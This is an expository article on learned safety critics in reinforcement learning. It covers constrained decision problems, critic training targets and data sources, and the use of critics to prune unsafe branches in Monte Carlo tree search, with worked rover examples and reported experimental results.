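# Learned safety critics and their use to prune unsafe branches in planning

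## Safety critics, cost constraints and tree search

A safety critic is a learned function that predicts how much harm will follow from taking a given action in a given situation, either as a probability of failure or as an expected amount of damage. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Engineers use safety critics to keep robots safe while they train, to check actions just before a machine carries them out, and to remove dangerous options from a planner's search before the planner explores them. This last use combines two older lines of work: constrained decision-making, which tracks harm separately from the task's objective, and tree search, which looks for good plans by simulating many possible futures.

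Suppose a rover has to reach a rock. It can take ten steps over a narrow ridge, with a one in ten chance of tipping over on the way, or thirty steps across flat ground, with no risk. The rover's position, tilt and battery level make up its *state*. Each move it can make is an *action*, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. Reaching the rock earns a *reward* of 100. A *discount factor*, γ, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.98, a reward ten steps away is worth about 82% of its full value, and a reward thirty steps away about 55%. If tipping over ends the trip, the ridge is worth 73.5 on average and the flat route 54.5, so a planner that maximizes only reward takes the ridge.

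One could subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the rover tips over. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave two reasons to be cautious about this. A penalty makes accidents rarer, but it doesn't show how likely an accident still is. Also, some harms should not be added to the same total as the gains. In a chemical plant, for example, the reward is the yield, and it seems wrong to count an explosion that could kill people as lost yield. The alternative is for the environment to give a separate number, the *cost*, for unsafe events. For the rover, the cost is 1 for tipping over and 0 for everything else.

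### The constrained decision problem

With reward and cost apart, the task is to collect as much reward as possible while cost stays within a limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, whatever the path that led there. In symbols, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

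$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that can happen under the policy. The *cost budget* $d$ is the largest expected total cost the policy may incur. Some authors use a separate discount factor for cost.

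Suppose the rover's budget is 0.05 and, for simplicity, its cost is undiscounted. The ridge has an expected cost of 0.1, which exceeds the budget, and the detour has an expected cost of zero. The detour is still not the best solution to the problem as stated, because a rover that chooses between the two routes by tossing a fair coin meets the budget, with an expected cost of exactly 0.05, and has a higher expected reward of 64. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) note in *Threshold UCT* that the best solution of a constrained problem may require such randomised policies.

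The coin toss conflicts with the everyday idea of safety, since the rover takes the full 10% risk on half its trips. This can happen because the limit applies to an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a budget on expected cost is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". Experimenters can also only estimate the expected cost, from a finite number of runs. Avoiding a cost by luck does not restore the budget either. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a 50/50 gamble that costs C when the agent loses adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost, whether the agent wins or loses.

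### What a safety critic predicts

Reinforcement learning already has a way of scoring single actions. The *action-value function* gives the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy π from then on. A safety critic is its counterpart for cost. *SGPC* (2026), a method for training policies under a cost limit, defines the two side by side:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

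The safety critic is a learned estimate of $Q_c^{\pi}$, now usually a neural network that engineers fit to recorded violations. The estimate includes costs that may come later, so the critic's value for the rover's first step onto the ridge is high even though the step itself does no damage and has a cost of 0. The value also depends on the policy π, because how the rover drives afterwards affects how dangerous the first step is.

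The meaning of a critic's output depends on the cost signal. If an unsafe event can happen many times in a run, the critic predicts the expected total cost, which doesn't show how that cost is distributed across runs. An expected cost of 0.5 can mean a 50% chance of one scraped wheel or a 1% chance of fifty. A critic of failure probability instead estimates the chance that any unsafe event occurs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares limits on expected cost with limits on failure probability. A probability limit requires the state to stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. With a suitable cost function, a cost budget can imply such a limit, but the two are not equivalent.

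Expected cost and the probability of failure are equal in one common case, when a violation costs 1, ends the run and is not discounted. The total cost of a run is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki proved this in 2005, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) make the same observation about their critic in *Recovery RL*. Discounting always makes the critic's value lower than the probability of failure, and the gap grows with the distance to the accident. If the rover's accident would come at the fifth step, a critic with γ = 0.98 gives the ridge a value of about 0.090 instead of 0.10. A limit of 0.095 would then allow the ridge, even if the critic had learned its target perfectly.

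The idea of a safety critic predates the term. Geibel and Wysotzki, using a definition Geibel published in 2001, treated the probability of ending in an "error state" as a second value function, learned from experience alongside the usual one. They tested this on a six-by-six grid with fatal squares along two edges, where 21% of moves went in an unintended direction, and set a risk limit of 0.13. The policy with the highest reward scored 0.46 on average but exceeded the limit on two squares, while the lowest-risk policy stayed within it everywhere and scored 0.442. Their algorithm found a policy between these two that kept every square within the limit. They then applied the algorithm to controlling a feed tank upstream of a distillation column.

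Three papers from 2020 turned this into a neural-network component called a safety critic. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained the critic on an easier task where failures did no harm, then transferred it to harder ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take control. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately trained theirs to overestimate danger. The definition has hardly changed since then. The $Q_c$ in *SGPC* is the same object, with a general cost in place of the 0/1 failure signal.

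### Monte Carlo tree search

A critic only scores actions that another part of the system proposes. In planning, these actions often come from *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for the board game Go. The root of the tree is the current state, each branch is an action, and each further node is a state that the action may lead to. A typical search repeats the same four phases 1,000 to 10,000 times, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs.

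1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branches down to a node that still has untried actions.
2. Expansion: it adds a new node for one of those actions.
3. Simulation: from the new node it plays on quickly to the end, in the simplest version with random moves, and notes the result.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path and updates the visit count and average result of every node along the way.

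When time runs out, the program plays the root action with the most visits. All the simulated steps run in a *planning model*, a fast, approximate simulator of the world.

Selection is the delicate phase, because the program has to divide its effort between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). In the form that Plaat gives for games, the program gives each child $i$ a score and picks the child with the largest:

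$$U_i=\frac{W_i}{N_i}+K\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i}} .$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of visits to the child so far, $W_i$ is the number of those visits that ended in a win, $N$ is the number of visits to the child's parent, and the constant $K$ controls how much the search explores. Planners outside games use the average reward instead of the win rate.

If two actions have had one simulation each, a win for A and a loss for B, then with $K$ = 1, A scores 1 + √(ln 2) = 1.83 and B scores 0.83, so the search chooses A. Even if every further simulation through A is a win, B's score keeps rising with the logarithm of the parent's visits, and B overtakes A once the parent has had ten visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that, in general, the number of visits to every action grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the total. This helps in ordinary planning because early bad luck cannot permanently rule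 out a good action, but with dangerous actions it means that the search keeps returning to futures that the constraint forbids.

The work a planner wastes on unsafe branches depends on the depth of the search. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that leaving out half of the actions at every level of a search $D$ levels deep would cut the work to $(1/2)^D$ of the original, or about a thousandth at ten levels. They were discussing poor actions, but the same arithmetic applies to unsafe ones. This is a best case, because it assumes that the planner knows which half to leave out.

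### Charging for cost or forbidding actions

Plain MCTS maximises a single number and has no place for a budget. One remedy is to put a price on cost. The planner then maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[\,J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\,\big],$$

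with $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the policy's expected total reward and cost. While cost runs over the budget, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. While cost stays under it, λ falls. In effect the algorithm looks for the right size of penalty, so that no engineer has to guess it.

The method has the advantage of putting the budget directly in the formula, and it keeps a risky action available if the reward justifies the penalty. In the rover example, however, a small change in λ can switch the planner from one route to the other. The ridge is worth 73.5 − 0.1λ and the detour 54.5, so the two are equal at λ = 190. Slightly below 190, the planner always takes the ridge and uses twice its budget; slightly above, it always takes the detour and uses none. Kurečka and colleagues make this objection to tree search with a single multiplier. Until λ settles on the right value, the search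 gathers its data from policies that are too timid or too reckless, which made it unstable in several of their experiments. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) add in *C-MCTS* that a planner that tunes λ while it searches needs many iterations, because it has to explore both safe and unsafe branches.

The other remedy is *pruning*. The planner uses the safety critic to evaluate each action and discards those whose predicted danger is above a threshold. A discarded action gets no node in the tree and no simulations, and neither does anything that would have followed it. Parthasarathy and colleagues prune in the expansion phase and use no multiplier during planning. Pruning does not trade reward against danger, so no reward, however large, can restore a pruned action.

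Pruning can also be stricter than the constrained problem requires. With a threshold of 0.05 on failure probability, pruning removes the ridge, and the rover takes the detour every time for a reward of 54.5. The coin toss also meets a budget of 0.05 and would have given a reward of 64. Many people would still prefer the detour, but that preference is about the risk of a single trip, which the budget does not limit.

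How cautiously an agent behaves depends on the critic's threshold. In a 2020 experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, a simulated agent could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. It took the longer route with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. The critic worked as an *action filter*, checking each proposed action just before the agent carried it out, without a search tree. Later planners such as C-MCTS moved the check inside the search, where the planner can still look for another route. A penalty for unsafe behaviour can also be combined with a filter. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier to apply the penalty during training, then had the trained policy redraw any action that the critic scored above the threshold.

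### Misses and false alarms

A learned critic can be wrong in two ways. A *miss* is an unsafe action that the critic judges safe. With the threshold at 0.05, an estimate of 0.03 for the ridge is a miss, because the true probability is 0.10. A *false alarm* is a safe action that the critic judges unsafe, such as the flat detour with an estimate of 0.07. Both errors are defined by the true probability, so the outcome of a single trip cannot show whether the critic was wrong. Rejecting the ridge is correct at this threshold even though nine in ten crossings end well.

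A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. A critic that overestimates danger has the same effect, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately trained theirs to do so. At the extreme, a critic that rejects every action never misses, but Kurečka and colleagues point out that an agent that never moves may be safe but "never does anything useful".

In a search tree, false alarms are also harder to correct than misses. A dangerous branch that the critic misses stays in the tree, so later simulations may reach the violation, provided that the planning model includes it and the planner tracks cost. UCT normally recovers from unlucky early simulations by revisiting branches, but it never revisits a branch pruned by a false alarm, so the planner cannot discover that the branch was safe. For the rover, the ridge route has already been correctly pruned, so one false alarm on the detour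 leaves no route.

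## Training a critic on constraint violations

Most of a critic's misses and false alarms come from how engineers trained it. The critic learns from *transitions*, which each record the state, the action, the next state, and whether the agent broke a constraint. A single transition rarely shows danger. For example, the record of the rover's first step onto the ridge looks much like one from flat ground. Training therefore has to carry information back from the step where the rover tips over to the steps that led there.

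### The training target

Take first the case where a violation ends the run. Let $c$ be 1 if the current state $s$ is a violation and 0 if it is not. Written out term by term, the critic's value is then

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\gamma^3 c_3+\dots\big].$$

Every term after the first contains a factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves γ times $(c_1+\gamma c_2+\gamma^2 c_3+\dots)$, and the part in brackets is the same kind of sum, begun one step later. Its expected value is $Q(s',a')$, the critic's value for the next state and the next action. If $s$ is already a violation, however, the run is over and there is no next step, so the second term has to vanish. A factor of $(1-c)$ takes care of this:

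$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Srinivasan et al. (2020) and Thananjeyan et al. (2020) both used this recursion. With γ = 0.98, a violation has a value of 1, a step that is certain to lead into it has 0.98, and the step before that has 0.96. A step that leads into the violation one time in ten, and otherwise to safety, has a value of 0.098.

The factor $(1-c)$ also keeps every value between 0 and 1. Without it, a rover lying on its side would incur a cost of 1 at each further step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, and the critic's output could not be read as a probability. Thananjeyan and colleagues also justify the factor by noting that a violation often stops a real robot, because it damages the robot or its surroundings.

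The factor $(1-c)$ would be a mistake where a cost can recur, because the critic would stop counting after the first cost. In the 2023 experiments of Parthasarathy and colleagues, a simulated rover incurs a cost of 1 for every sensor reading, and its discounted total may not exceed 1. A critic trained with the factor would ignore the cost of every reading after the first. Their critic estimates the full sum, so its recursion omits the factor.

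The recursion also needs a policy to supply the next action $a'$. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted the critic to describe an agent that takes only actions the critic accepts, since their agent would later act that way. But their code takes the next action in the target from the unrestricted policy. Early in training, the critic rated almost every action as dangerous, so an agent restricted by it would have rejected most safe actions.

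### How far ahead the critic can see

The discount factor determines how early a danger shows up in the critic's output. A violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has the value $\gamma^k$. At 20 steps, this is 0.36 for $\gamma = 0.95$, which Parthasarathy and colleagues used, and 0.0008 for $\gamma = 0.7$, the default of Srinivasan and colleagues. Srinivasan and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.65 for their navigation task.

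The threshold also affects how early the filter rejects unsafe actions. Srinivasan and colleagues rejected actions scoring above 0.1 by default. With γ = 0.7, an action that makes a fall unavoidable six steps later scores 0.118 and is rejected, but if the fall is seven steps away, the action scores 0.082 and passes. This is a short horizon for a walking robot whose runs last up to 500 steps.

Discounting helps a safety critic distinguish between levels of risk. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) points out that if a system faces some risk at every step forever, its eventual probability of failure may be 1 almost everywhere. Suppose a walking robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step on one kind of ground and a 10% chance on rougher ground. Over 500 steps, its probability of falling is 99% on the first and practically 100% on the second,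 so a critic without a discount would give both nearly the same value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, if the risk per step stays the same, the values are 0.023 and 0.19, which a threshold of 0.1 separates.

Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics' predictions as maps at different discount factors. With a higher discount factor, the predicted danger rose more gradually toward an obstacle, which gave an earlier warning. When the discount factor was too high, high values covered so much of the map that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

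*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) sets the horizon directly, labeling each recorded state by whether a violation follows within the next $H$ steps. Unsafe labels get less weight in training when the violation is further off, because a distant violation is weaker evidence that the state was already dangerous.

### Where the violations come from

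If the data contain no violations, $c$ is 0 in every record, and a critic that outputs 0 for every action satisfies the recursion. Training a useful critic therefore requires letting violations happen or staging them.

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, pre-trains the agent in an environment that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, a slow-moving robot or a setting with a person standing by. A simple signal marks each failure, such as a fall or a dropped object. The agent learns an easy version of the task with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as success, so it fails often enough to supply examples. It also draws several candidate actions and prefers those that the current critic scores just below the safety threshold, because their outcomes show most clearly where the boundary lies. The critic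 trains on a small store of recent runs, because data from earlier, less competent policies would inflate its estimates of risk.

The agent then moves to the harder target task, where the trained critic filters its actions. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays below the threshold throughout this second phase. However, the proof assumes an exact critic, a safe action in every safe state, and pre-training data that cover every state and action the agent will encounter later. The last assumption is difficult to satisfy when the target task is harder than the pre-training task, and the authors do not claim that their experiments satisfy it.

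In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues staged the violations in advance. For navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For Object Extraction, where a gripper must lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. These demonstrations only have to show violations, so they can be produced without knowing how to do the task. The table gives the dataset size, discount factor and threshold for each task. The last column shows how many steps away an unavoidable violation can be and still score above the threshold.

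| Task | Transitions | With a violation | Discount factor | Threshold | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 (5.7%) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 (9.7%) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 (11.6%) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 (1.8%) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 (4.5%) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
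| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 (17.3%) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 (10.8%) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

On the surgical robot, a neural network labeled the constraint violations. It used the robot's readings and joint positions to predict whether the arm was touching an obstacle, so some of the labels used to train the critic may have been wrong.

A planner with a cost budget has more use for some violations than for others. Parthasarathy and colleagues single out *cost-critical* states, where the choice of action decides whether the expected cost stays within the budget $d$. In such a state at least one action is under the budget and at least one is over it:

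$$\min_{a} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\;<\;d\;<\;\max_{a} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

With a budget of 0.05, the fork between the ridge and the detour is a cost-critical state for the rover, because only one of the two routes stays within the budget. A spot far out on the plain is not cost-critical, because every action there is safe. The middle of the ridge is not cost-critical either if turning back is as risky as going on. An error in the critic does the most harm at the fork, but a given policy rarely visits cost-critical states.

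To collect more of them, C-MCTS gathers data with a tree-search planner in the training simulator and varies λ, the price on cost, as it does so. After each round $k$, the algorithm adjusts λ according to how far the policy's expected cost $V_C$ was from the budget:

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{k-1}+\frac{\alpha_0}{k}\,\big(V_C-d\big).$$

The constant $\alpha_0$ sets the step size, which shrinks each round. With $\alpha_0$ = 4, a policy that overshoots its budget by 0.5 raises λ by 2 in the first round but only by 0.2 in the tenth. The policy goes from taking too many risks to being too cautious as λ increases. As λ settles, the costs of the runs cluster around the budget. The rounds end when the cost is just under the budget, and the critic then trains on the runs from every round.

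The planner uses the new critic to prune branches while gathering the next dataset, and the cycle repeats until a test in the training simulator shows that the planner stays within its budget. Repeating the cycle is effective at correcting misses, because when the critic passes a dangerous action, the planner tries it in the simulator and the resulting violation enters the next dataset. It is less effective at correcting false alarms, because pruned branches produce no data.

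Because the runs come from so many policies, the same action in the same state can have a high cost in one run and a low cost in another, depending on what the agent did next. Parthasarathy and colleagues considered giving more weight to runs from the later values of λ, but found that repeated retraining and an ensemble of critics dealt with the problem, though this may require more data.

The quality of the planner and simulator used in training also affected the critic. On a seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks, training with a planner that looked only a short way ahead produced a critic that later allowed cost violations, because it had learned the costs of a worse policy than the one it was meant to keep safe. In a separate test, the training simulator overstated how well the rover's sensor worked. The agent was safer when this error was at most 11.7% than when it reached 32.5%.

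None of these papers tests the three sources of data on a common task, so the choice mostly depends on where failures can be tolerated. A good simulator makes it possible to use the C-MCTS procedure, which suits tree search best because the planner generates the data. Staged violations need less equipment, but they cover only the accidents someone thought to stage.

### Fitting the network

Training the critic is a form of regression. For each transition, the algorithm computes a target and adjusts the network to bring its output closer to that target, usually by reducing the squared difference. A *Monte Carlo* target is the discounted cost that the run accumulated from that step to its end. A one-step *temporal-difference* target is the right-hand side of the recursion, with the critic's current estimate in place of the unknown future cost. The Monte Carlo target requires a complete episode,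 while the temporal-difference target is available after every step (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

The more important difference is that Monte Carlo targets are noisier. Suppose ten recorded trips begin with the same unusual step onto the ridge, where the true risk is 10%. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten trips end well, in which case Monte Carlo targets would train the critic to rate the step as perfectly safe. If 500 other trips joined the ridge one step later, a one-step target for the unusual step would use the critic's value for that next state, which is estimated from all 510 trips.

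Parthasarathy and colleagues chose one-step targets because an earlier constrained planner had relied on Monte Carlo estimates of cost, which varied so much that the planner behaved too cautiously. Their version, SARSA(0), uses the next action that the agent took in the recorded data. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two kinds of target on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks. Both have the same expected value in theory, but the network trained on one-step targets tracked task progress much more consistently. That network predicted success instead of violations, but the problem is similar because in both cases a run yields a single yes or no at its end.

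One-step targets are biased as long as the critic's estimates are wrong, as they are at the start of training, the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. They also pass information back slowly. If the critic is a table of values that all start at zero, a violation 20 steps away may need 20 passes through the data before it affects the estimate for the first step. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a method for keeping humanoid robots safe, addresses this by blending one-step targets with longer ones. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a critic for legged robots on both kinds of target at once. Its loss function is asymmetric to discourage errors that make an unsafe state look safe, even if that means more false alarms.

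Another difficulty is that the critic's own output appears in its target, so every update moves the target and errors can compound. The standard remedy is a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly and supplies the estimates used in the targets. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, a rate that closes half the gap in about 139 updates.

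They also trained two critics and used the higher of the two danger estimates, which guards against underestimating danger. A policy that searches for the action with the lowest predicted danger tends to find actions for which one critic's estimate is too low, and a second critic is less likely to be wrong about the same actions.

C-MCTS extends this to an ensemble, because tree search applies the critic to a very wide range of situations, including some that never occurred in training. A single network still outputs a number for these, with no sign that it is a guess. Networks that start from different random weights tend to make similar predictions where they had plenty of data and different ones elsewhere. Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore record the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and ignore predictions whose standard deviation is too large. This separates uncertainty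 about the outcome from uncertainty due to missing data. The ridge will always be risky, however many trips the rover records, and the networks can all predict a risk of 10%. If their predictions differ widely, that suggests missing data, which more trips could supply. Similar predictions can still be wrong, though, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

Other ways of combining an ensemble's predictions are more cautious. The receding-horizon critic of 2026 uses *conditional value at risk*, the average of only the most pessimistic predictions.

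Gaps in the data matter more when a critic is trained on a fixed dataset, because no more data can be collected. The recursion for the best possible behaviour takes the minimum danger over all next actions, including actions missing from the dataset. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) warns that this makes the critic underestimate danger. Its method, FOCAL, replaces the minimum with a regression over recorded actions that favours the safer ones. It also trains the critics separately from the policy, because training them together can be unstable.

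### What the trained critics achieved

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in 2020 on three simulated tasks, each with an easy version for pre-training and a harder one for the test. In a navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell into a pit in about 1% of cases while it learned. All the methods compared eventually solved the task, but only SQRL was safe while learning.

The second task used a model of the Minitaur, a four-legged robot. It first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. In this second phase it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. Both robots used the same learning algorithm and pre-training, so this is a fair test of the critic's contribution. Still, 5% is a lot for a real machine. The second phase lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 runs, so if the 5% refers to runs, the robot fell at least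 50 times.

In the third task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom practised rotating a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method. The agent without a critic dropped it more often but rotated it better, which Srinivasan and colleagues attributed to SQRL's critic being too cautious.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, running each method ten times, and on a da Vinci surgical robot, running each method three times. The robot had to use camera images to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The recovery policy's only objective was to lower the critic's value. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher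 than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. A ratio like this can exaggerate differences when violations are very rare. But every method that used a critic had the same data and pre-training, so the advantage came from how Recovery RL used the critic.

They then tested the method on Object Extraction with parts removed. Performance fell sharply without pre-training on the staged violations but much less without further training during the task, so most of the useful knowledge was already in the staged data. Reducing these data from 20,000 transitions to 1,000 did little harm, but reducing them further hurt performance. If the set of 1,000 had the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18 of them. This is encouraging for settings where each violation does damage, but the result comes from one task with a single kind of accident.

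In Object Extraction, at least 95% of the remaining violations happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation that the recovery policy could not handle. On the surgical robot, by contrast, the recovery policy was not active at any of the violations, so the critic had missed every one. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there.

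*SEVI* (2026) and *SafeExplorer* (2026) keep this design, which combines a task policy with a recovery policy, but replace its parts. *SEVI* applies it to real-world learning and trains the recovery policy on 200 trajectories that operators recorded by remote control, close to the point of failure. *SafeExplorer* trains its recovery policies for 3 to 10 million simulated steps per robot, but the one for a four-legged "ant" remained unreliable, so the agent could detect a danger in time and still fail to escape it.

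### Learning from few violations or none

Recovery RL needs violations from the environment where the agent will work. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) relaxed this requirement for robots whose behaviour changes, for instance because a joint loses power. It used *meta-learning*, which trains a network's initial weights so that a few more training steps can adapt them to a new case. The critic first learned from several versions of a robot or environment, then adapted to an unfamiliar one using a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller than each of the earlier ones. In the two navigation tasks, the smaller datasets held about 100 and 200 transitions, with 15 and 36 violations.

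Across five simulated tasks, MESA cut violations by up to half with little change in task performance. The gain was clearest on two running robots with a disabled joint. In navigation, a critic trained on all the data together did almost as well, probably because the safe routes hardly changed from one version to the next. For one of the running robots, 10,000 transitions from the new version were enough, but results worsened with 5,000. The method still depended on recorded violations, and the earlier datasets for this robot contained about 14,000 of them.

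Two methods from 2026 use no unsafe data and learn from experts who obeyed unspecified constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) lowers the critic's estimate of reward in states unlike those the experts visited. In four simulated tasks, this led to fewer violations than methods that try to infer the constraint explicitly, but it earned less reward where the robot had to handle objects. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) instead infers the constraint from 50,000 expert transitions. On five tasks, it had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than a rival method trained with an additional 200,000 transitions. Both methods are limited because the demonstrations don't always show whether an expert avoided a place because it is dangerous or because there is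 nothing to gain there.

Another option is to write down what people already know about the danger. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a description of the constraint into a cost function. The paper starts from a common situation in robotics, where an operator stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something, so the dataset contains only safe states. In some of these states, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operator had not intervened. A critic trained only on this dataset treats those states as safe.

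PROCO prompts a language model to write a short program that marks each state as safe or unsafe. The prompt describes the task, the meaning of the sensor readings and the constraint in ordinary words, and it specifies a conservative program that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. The program must recognise all 100 held-out unsafe examples and mark between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe. If it fails either check, the language model receives the percentages and tries again, up to ten times.

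In one task, a robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres away from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The language model's first program marked everything within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which covered only 2% of the safe data. The second program widened the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres and marked 40% of that data. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres, and PROCO accepted it.

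PROCO also learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to predict what would have happened after the recorded states if the robot had acted a little differently. Predicted steps that lead to a marked state serve as the missing violations. The model's errors build up with every step, so long predictions are unreliable. The deliberate false alarms widen the danger zone and bring the marked states closer to the recorded ones, so shorter predictions can reach them. In the main experiments, a single predicted step was enough.

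Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, after removing every unsafe record from the training data. A result could include some violations and still count as safe, as long as it stayed within a set limit. Adding PROCO raised the number of tasks with safe results from 0 to 15 for the method that performed best with it, and from 1 to 12 and from 2 to 8 for the other two. Both checks on the program contributed to this improvement. The best combination's average cost was 1.45 with no rounds of correction, above the limit of 1, and 0.60 with up to ten rounds.

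For the best combination, average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the dataset. Some of the lost reward had come from unsafe behaviour, so a safe policy could not have earned it. Some may have been lost because safe states were marked as unsafe. When Xue and colleagues gave both versions the full set of real violations, PROCO was still safer but earned less reward, so the invented violations are most useful when real ones are scarce. All of these tests concern trained policies. In a tree search, a critic with the same wide margins would remove every route that passes within 0.45 metres of a hazard, including safe ones.

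## Pruning a search tree with the critic

C-MCTS, a 2023 planner by Parthasarathy and colleagues, uses its trained critic only during expansion, to prune actions that would exceed the cost budget.

### The rule at a leaf

Suppose the selection phase has used UCT to reach a leaf $t$ steps below the root, through the states $s_0,\dots,s_t$ and the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$. The expansion phase then has six steps.

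1. For every action $a$ at the leaf, the program computes the mean and the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions.
2. It sets aside every prediction whose standard deviation is above a limit, $\sigma_{\max}$.
3. For the other actions, it takes the mean as the cost estimate $\hat Q_c(s_t,a)$.
4. It adds up the discounted cost already paid on the path from the root: $C_{\text{path}}=c(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,c(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\gamma^{t-1}c(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
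5. It marks an action as unsafe if $C_{\text{path}}+\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a)>d$, where $d$ is the cost budget.
6. It adds a branch for every action that it has not marked.

Step 5 includes the factor $\gamma^t$ because cost is discounted from the leaf in the critic's estimate but from the root in the budget.

In an example with a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost budget of 1, a leaf two steps below the root has a path cost of 0.3. The critic predicts further costs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three actions. Multiplying these by 0.95² = 0.9025 and adding 0.3 gives totals of 0.75, 0.93 and 1.11, so the planner prunes only the third action, whose total exceeds the budget.

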